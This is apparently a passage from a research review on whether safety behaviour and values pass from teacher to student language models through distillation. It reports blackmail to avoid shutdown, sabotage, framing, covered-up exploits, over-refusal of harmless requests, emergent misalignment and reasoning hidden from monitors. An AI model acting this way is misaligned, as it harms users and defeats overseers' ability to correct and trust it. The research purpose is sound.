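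In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with 40,961 harmful requests in eight categories and had DeepSeek-R1 respond to each, given the policy for its category. GPT-4o rated the responses for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the researchers kept 1,000 of these, balanced by topic and source. They fine-tuned models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ordinary instruction-tuned models on this set, once with the reasoning and once with the answers alone. The table gives the average percentage of safe responses on four benchmarks.

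| Student | Before | Reasoning and answers | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

Training on a stronger model's safety responses worked here. DeepSeek-R1's students had already trained on its writing, so its reasoning was probably familiar to them, but the instruction-tuned models improved too. Each kind of student did better with text in the form it normally writes, which includes reasoning for the reasoning models but not for the others. Average reasoning scores fell by 1.1 to 3.0 points in four of the five R1 students tested and rose by 1.3 points in the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

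The choice of examples greatly affected the results. Trained on 1,000 examples that GPT-4o had rated lower, the 7-billion-parameter R1 student reached 83.9% instead of 93.3%. Trained on all 40,000 examples of SafeChain, an earlier set of safety reasoning by a model of the DeepSeek-R1 family, it reached only 70.6%.

Filtering matters because the teacher is not especially safe by default. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developers rate its inherent safety as moderate, comparable to that of GPT-4o in May 2024. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that it gave harmful responses to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. The students learned from filtered responses that the teacher wrote under a policy, and they ended up safer than the teacher's usual behaviour would suggest.

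This difference in selection may also explain why SFT succeeded where DPO on GPT-4o's responses failed. Every target in STAR-1 had passed a safety check, whereas the DPO labels depended only on which model wrote each response. The losses also differ. To lower the SFT loss, the student has to make the safe response itself more likely, and learning to tell two models' responses apart isn't enough.

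SFT can still teach a model to refuse direct harmful requests but not all reworded ones. For *RealSafe-R1* (2025), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-R1 to refuse whenever it noticed a clear risk, and trained its students on 15,000 of the resulting refusals. The harm score of the 32-billion-parameter student on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, fell from 0.25 to 0.00. Under an attack called PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request, it fell from 0.73 to 0.27. Average scores on general tests, including mathematics and programming, stayed about the same.

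But the 7-billion-parameter student also began to refuse almost everything that looked dangerous. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar, it refused 98.0% of the unsafe requests, up from 35.5% before training, and 88.8% of the safe ones, up from 8.4%. The largest student distinguished the two much better, refusing 81.0% of the unsafe requests and 18.8% of the safe ones. The training set contained only requests that deserved a refusal, so a student could fit it by refusing any request that sounded risky. Wang, Tu and colleagues reduced the same problem by adding 915 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones. Two students then answered 78.1% of borderline but safe requests, up from 68.9%, but their safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

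*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training students on a teacher's responses made them less safe, even though the training was meant to protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

### Safety text from the student itself

If a student can already refuse harmful requests but rarely does, it can write its own safety training text. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) told students that a prompt was harmful and that they should refuse it, kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, and trained the students on those responses with SFT, leaving out the instruction. Under Qwen3-1.7B, these responses had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1.

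The argument for training the student on its own responses, with the unsafe ones discarded, is that this moves the student no further than necessary from its original distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues made the same argument about correct answers. Telling the student to refuse also shifts the distribution it samples from, so responses written under that instruction can be somewhat further from what it would otherwise write.

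Lee and colleagues scored safety by averaging three rates of harmful answers with the rate of refusing harmless requests, so lower is better. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6 before training, 29.4 after training on SafeChain, 15.4 after STAR-1 and 4.5 after training on its own text. R1-Distill-8B, however, scored better after STAR-1 (13.6) than after training on its own text (19.1). STAR-1 lowered its average reasoning score by about three points, while training on its own text barely lowered it.

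Low perplexity alone was not enough to improve the score. When Qwen3-8B wrote the responses without the instruction, and the researchers kept only prompts for which all five sampled responses were safe, the score after training was 21.3, slightly worse than at the start. A prompt that the student answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing this filter, so the filter keeps mostly requests that the student already refuses.

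In one experiment, two models of similar size were each trained on safety text written by the other. Training R1-Distill-1.5B on text by Qwen3-1.7B improved its safety score by 14.3 points but lowered its reasoning scores. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points in reasoning when trained on text by R1-Distill-1.5B. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned better to begin with, so its loss may have come from copying weaker reasoning as well as an unfamiliar style.

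*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OPSA, a version of on-policy distillation. The student responds to a plain prompt, and a frozen copy of the student that is also given a safety instruction scores every token of the response. The table shows average results for five students with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on prompts from SafeChain. Higher is better in both columns.

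| Training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SFT on a 70-billion-parameter teacher's text (SafeChain) | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| SFT on the student's own text (ThinkSafe) | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| Scoring the student's samples (OPSA) | 89.7 | 67.9 |

Switching from the teacher's text to the student's own also changed the content, because only the student was instructed to refuse. The gain from scoring the student's samples comes from a cleaner comparison, but it does not appear in every test. OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe against PAIR in three of the five students. In a similar comparison by Lee and colleagues on Qwen3-0.6B, on-policy self-distillation improved the safety score by less than a point over SFT on the student's own text and took 37.2 hours of training instead of 2.6.

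Fu and colleagues also found that the safety instruction changed the model's predictions most in the first ten tokens of a response, and that the effect faded after about 30. The effect was large at words such as "Sure" and "Certainly", which begin a compliant answer. The decision to refuse thus involves few tokens, and the text after them may be quite predictable even to a student that usually complies.

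Other work from 2026 also suggests that safety training largely brings out behaviour the student already has. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that ten examples were enough to make reasoning models refuse effectively. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher was a version of the student altered so strongly towards refusal that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. On-policy distillation from this teacher made the students safer without passing on its habit of refusing harmless instructions. These results may not carry over to a base model with no safety training, which has less safe behaviour to bring out.

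### What remains of the old behaviour

A student that has copied safety reasoning can still revert to its earlier behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six students on safety reasoning from seven teachers. Larger teachers were safer but did not reliably produce safer students, much as stronger reasoners did not reliably produce better students. Small teachers damaged the students' other skills more. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost about half of its general performance after copying a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

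The researchers then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. Many requests that had got an unsafe response on a single attempt got safe responses more than half the time. In the unsafe responses, the student's predictions were closer to its predictions before training. In some of these responses, the student still produced the kind of safety reasoning it had copied, but then complied with the request.

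This suggested choosing, from the eight responses, the one whose internal representation differed most from the original model's. Doing so cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU. Choosing by perplexity raised that rate by 8% to 32% on the same three benchmarks.

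## Whether values pass from teacher to student

A value here means a disposition that guides a model's choices in situations its training text did not cover, whether or not the model feels or believes anything. Some of Pathmanathan and Huang's student models had learned to talk like a careful model, but their careful language did not determine what they did. By this definition, these students had acquired at most part of the teacher's concern for safety.

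### Telling a value from a phrase

Suppose a student trains on a teacher's answers to bank customers, and the answers often stress honesty. Afterwards the student writes "I want to be transparent with you" much more often. It may have become more honest or only have learned the phrase, and more conversations with bank customers won't show which.

It can help to test the student in a new kind of situation, such as asking it to summarize the results of a program it wrote that partly failed. The new case should differ from the training cases in more than its topic, because a student can reuse a phrase from banking examples in insurance ones without any change in its priorities. The tester can also apply pressure, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that gives the student a goal that conflicts with honesty. Or the tester can give the student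 software tools and see whether it reports the failed run or deletes the log.

Tests of what a student does matter because judge models grade text, and a student can earn a good grade by copying the right phrases. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

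Even a change in stated preferences is hard to interpret. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments on preferences use teachers that favour something, such as owls. A student that starts to mention owls may have acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of an owl. Testing a teacher that dislikes owls would help to distinguish these possibilities. If its student also began to name the owl as its favourite animal, the student would have acquired only the concept.

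### The argument that values do not pass

The pessimistic argument starts from the premise that a student assigns low probability to a teacher's expression of a value the student lacks, because the student seldom expresses that value itself. Lee and colleagues' perplexity figures for safety reasoning fit this premise, but much of the difference between the teacher's text and the student's may be style. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the premise is more likely to hold if it covers only a few decisive tokens.

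The next premise is that the student learns only the surface form of such text. SFT trains the student to predict the next token, and it can predict a refusal from the wording of a request without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The smaller student in *RealSafe-R1* showed this behavior.

The student will therefore state values that don't guide its behavior, much as Schulman argued that the student will state facts it doesn't know.

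Extending the results on unknown facts to values is an analogy, though, and the experiments do not test it. Nothing else the student has learned implies the year a bridge opened, so each such fact needs its own training example. Values may be stored differently, because a single disposition, such as putting a customer's interests before a sale, can account for thousands of different responses, and the updates from those responses may reinforce one another.

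The student may also represent the value already. Pretraining text is full of honest and dishonest characters, and a pretrained model can write both. Training then has to make one of them the default, which may take much less training than teaching a new fact. Xie, Huang and colleagues found that ten examples could make reasoning models refuse, which is some evidence for this idea, although earlier safety training may have made those models easier to change.

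### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a teacher's trait can pass to a student through text that never expresses it, which should not happen if students learn only surface form. They called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats it with open models. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every response that contains anything but numbers and separators. A student trained on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

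The usual explanation concerns gradients. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through the simplest case, in which a single gradient step gave the teacher its trait. For language models, the argument runs as follows. Teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher's training moves its parameters by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any prompt, related or not, this changes the teacher's logits by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ describes how the logits respond to the parameters. If the student now trains to match the teacher's distribution on that prompt, its first update is

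$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top H J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $H$ is the curvature matrix of the softmax, $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. The overlap between the two changes is therefore

$$\langle \Delta_S, \Delta_T\rangle \approx \eta\,(J\Delta_T)^\top H\,(J\Delta_T) \;\ge\; 0$$

because $H$ has no negative eigenvalues. The student's update never points away from the teacher's. If $\Delta_T$ was a gradient step on a loss that rewards loving cats, a small enough student update cannot raise that loss either, whatever the prompt was about. SFT on text sampled from the teacher gives the same update on average, since it lowers the same forward KL.

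The guarantee is weak for any one prompt. Suppose a model has two parameters and one output, and the teacher's training moved the parameters by (1, 2). On an unrelated prompt, the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first parameter and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 3 − 2 = 1 higher than the student's. To close the gap, the student moves in the direction (3, −1). This lowers the second parameter, which the teacher's training had raised, and the cosine between the two changes is only 0.14. Over many prompts, the parts of the student's updates that match the teacher's change add up, and the rest can cancel.

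The derivation does not apply to a student with a different starting point, because its logits respond differently to parameter changes and its parameters may not correspond to the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same for a skill, counting letters. A Qwen3.6 teacher with 97.6% accuracy at the task answered unrelated instructions, and a student built on the same model improved at counting letters after training on those answers. A student from the Nemotron family reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

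Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because the student has to link the same odd distribution of numbers to the same bias. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the initialization, pretraining data, model size and architecture, and found that the teacher and student need not share any of them. Its experiments used base models rather than chat models, and transfer between different models sometimes worked in only one direction. A shared starting point probably makes the effect much easier to produce. A developer who trains a small student to imitate a large teacher from another family can't assume that values will transfer or that they won't.

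A preference that passes from teacher to student does not always qualify as a value. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, with its default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. In the most successful setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. The figure was 12.9% when the student was tested without a system prompt, and 19.9% when the prompt called it ChatGPT. The preference depended largely on the word "Qwen" in the prompt. When the researchers switched off the trained changes at that word alone, most of the effect disappeared.

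They also found that the effect required LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that LoRA is not required, so this limit may not apply to base models. But if changing the system prompt can remove a preference, that preference does not hold in new situations.

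### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is better evidence that a disposition can spread. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned models on responses containing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general prompts, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, had no such effect.

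The educational version also taught the models to write flawed code, so the flaws alone evidently did not cause the broad change. A plausible explanation is that the models learned what sort of assistant would slip flawed code to an unsuspecting user, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. If so, a student can learn much more than surface form from narrow text.

The finding is weaker evidence that a teacher can pass on good values. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as an erosion of earlier safety training, and a model may lose a restraint more easily than it acquires one.

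Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, asked how far such misalignment spreads and whether a teacher can pass it on. They sorted prompts by domain (medicine, finance or sports) and by task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization), then fine-tuned each model on harmful responses from one combination of the two. Misalignment carried over to new domains more than to new tasks. For instance, a model trained to give harmful medical tutoring often remained harmful when it tutored people in finance, but was less harmful when it summarized text.

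Part of this difference may arise because some prompts leave more room for plausible but harmful advice. A question about a risky investment leaves more room than a request to summarize a passage, and prompts with more room drew more misaligned responses. But the researchers also built an artificial language in which every task had two equally coherent answers, one of them arbitrarily labelled as misaligned, and the trained answer still carried over to similar tasks more than to similar domains. It spread furthest from tasks that the model had learned well. On the hardest task, the spread to other domains roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%, when all the pretraining examples showed the "misaligned" answer instead of about a third of them. Familiarity with a behaviour can thus help later training to generalize it, as we would expect if the student already represented the disposition.

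### Misalignment passed on by scores alone

Askin and colleagues then used the misaligned models as teachers. Each student started from the same aligned model as its teacher and trained only on harmless prompts. They compared SFT on the teacher's text, off-policy distillation on the teacher's full distribution, and on-policy distillation. For the two methods that used the teacher's text, they first used Gemini-2.5-Flash to remove any misaligned responses.

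The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's test responses that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over four teachers. The rate was 6.7% before training and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Training | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The on-policy result bears most directly on the pessimistic argument. The student wrote all the text itself, so the text was likely and contained no teacher phrases to copy, yet most of the misalignment still passed to it. The student became just as misaligned when the researchers filtered out the few misaligned responses it wrote by chance before each update, so training was not merely amplifying those responses.

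The content of the text mattered surprisingly little. When the misaligned teachers' distributions over the reference solutions to mathematics problems were all that a student learned from, its misalignment rate still rose to 21.8%. In another experiment, with Qwen3-14B, one model wrote the responses and a different one supplied the probabilities. Each model had learned to misbehave in one setting:

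| Teacher misaligned in | Text by a model misaligned in | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |

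Where the student misbehaved changed completely with the teacher but hardly at all with the writer. The choice of prompts mainly affected how much misalignment passed to the student. In SFT the teacher can influence the student only through the text, so this separation between writer and teacher applies to distillation with probabilities.

Students also learned good behaviour from their teachers. When Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train students they had previously misaligned, all three methods brought misalignment back close to its original level. Misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. The researchers suspect that the students' earlier safety training explains the difference. If so, the aligned teacher would have been restoring a disposition the student once had, which is easier than instilling a new one.

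All these students shared a starting point with their teachers, which is the most favourable case for the gradient argument. The teachers were altered copies of the students, not stronger models. The tests graded written answers and covered new situations well, but they did not examine what the students would do with tools or under pressure.

### Teaching the reasons for a choice

Anthropic researchers have tested choices in action. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional scenarios in which a model acting as an autonomous agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over the three scenarios. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different kinds of text:

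| Training text | Tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

In every response in the second row, the model resisted a temptation much like those in the test, but training on these responses achieved little. For the next two rows, the researchers gave the model an instruction favouring openness and respect for rules while it wrote its responses, then removed the instruction before training. The model made the same choices in these responses but explained them. The advice in the last row came from ordinary conversations in which a user, not the model, faced the dilemma. This advice resembled the test least but worked with a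 small fraction of the text.

Training on test-like dilemmas lowered misbehaviour in those scenarios but not in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of conduct. The student trained on advice did best in the audits. This result matters more by the definition of a value, because it shows that the disposition extends beyond the kind of case in which researchers had measured it.

Claude Sonnet 4, the model in training, wrote the advice itself, so there was no stronger teacher, and the text was probably less foreign to the student than another company's would have been. The model first answered under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. It then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without this final rewriting, the rate of unethical actions was 19%. The rewritten answers were presumably less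 likely for the student than its plain ones, yet the student learned far more from them. But Kutasov and colleagues do not report how probable either version was, and the versions also differed in content.

The researchers also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems that behave well, then gave them ordinary chat training. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from question-and-answer text. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model trained to answer questions about unfamiliar material may learn that the assistant makes things up, which is essentially Schulman's argument. This gives some support to the analogy with facts, but only for knowledge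 of what the values are.

A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check, the researchers compared many training runs and found that models with better recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since training on more text could improve all three separately. But even after training, models answered questions about what "Claude" thinks differently from questions about what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI another name. The researchers believe that in such cases the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. Kang and colleagues' students similarly fell back on the typical training answer when asked unfamiliar factual questions.

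Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, gave a more sceptical judgement seven months later. Lindsey thinks that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training methods generalized much better than others, but even the best may be unreliable. They acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful conduct in untested situations.

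### Character training in small models

Small students have also learned a character from a larger model of a different family. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote short constitutions for 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and secretly malicious ones and one devoted to human flourishing. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following a constitution. The students, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then used DPO to train each student to favor the teacher's answers over its own, with an SFT term added to the loss.

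This design did worst for safety in *More is Less*. It may have worked better here because the goal was different. Learning to tell the teacher's answers from its own is irrelevant to a student's safety, but when the answers differ mainly in persona, that distinction is close to what the developers want to teach.

In a further stage, each student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained on them with SFT. This text was likely for the student because the student had written it, but it described the new persona in detail that the constitution lacked. The researchers then had the original model answer a prompt, asked the trained student to continue, and used a classifier to identify the persona from the continuation. The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after both stages for Llama, from 0.66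 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. The students also kept their personas better than prompted models did when users told them to stop role-playing. Since the second stage also added more training, the gain may not be due to the source of the text.

Another test offered the student two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model then guessed the choice from the answer. The three students' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The students came from three model families but ended up with similar preferences, so a shared starting point is not necessary when the text itself expresses the character. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the same model as the teacher, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity.

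These tests include pressure and a kind of choice, but they mostly measure style. When asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style. A classifier that recognizes these styles does not measure whether a loving persona would give up a goal to spare someone harm.

Multiple-choice questions provide an accidental test of the malicious persona in which manner plays no part, because they are scored by the probability of each option. Malicious Llama fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU and from 59.2% to 41.9% on the science test ARC Challenge, while loving Llama lost about two points on MMLU and one on ARC Challenge. Malicious Qwen lost less than a point on MMLU. The malicious persona's constitution included instructions to mislead people, so Llama may have carried that aim into a new format. But the persona's training answers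 also contained subtle errors, which could have damaged Llama's knowledge or taught it to prefer wrong answers.

### What each side can claim

Students can sometimes learn more than surface form from a teacher. Dispositions have passed to students without any text to imitate, and advice has changed how a model acted in situations quite unlike the advice. But the students in the clearest experiments learned from altered copies of themselves or from their own rewritten text. The character experiments show that a small student can acquire a persona from a larger teacher in another model family and keep it under some pressure, but they don't show that the persona governs consequential choices.

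Three results fit the pessimists' prediction that training will fail to generalize. A preference for wolves depended on the word "Qwen", good behaviour weakened when the AI had another name, and some training fixed the tested scenarios and little else. But these results don't support the pessimists' first premise, that the failures start with unlikely text. The wolf preference came from lists of numbers, and the responses that did least to prevent blackmail were ones the model wrote itself, without any special instruction.

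None of these experiments varied the probability of value-laden text while keeping its content the same. Ren, Wu and Liu's work on mathematics suggests how to do it. Researchers could take one set of ethical judgements with their reasons, have a model paraphrase them into versions that the student finds more and less likely, and train a copy of the student on each. They could then give both copies real tools and tempt them to act against those values. If the pessimistic argument is right, the copy trained on the less likely version should talk about its values just as well but act on them less often.
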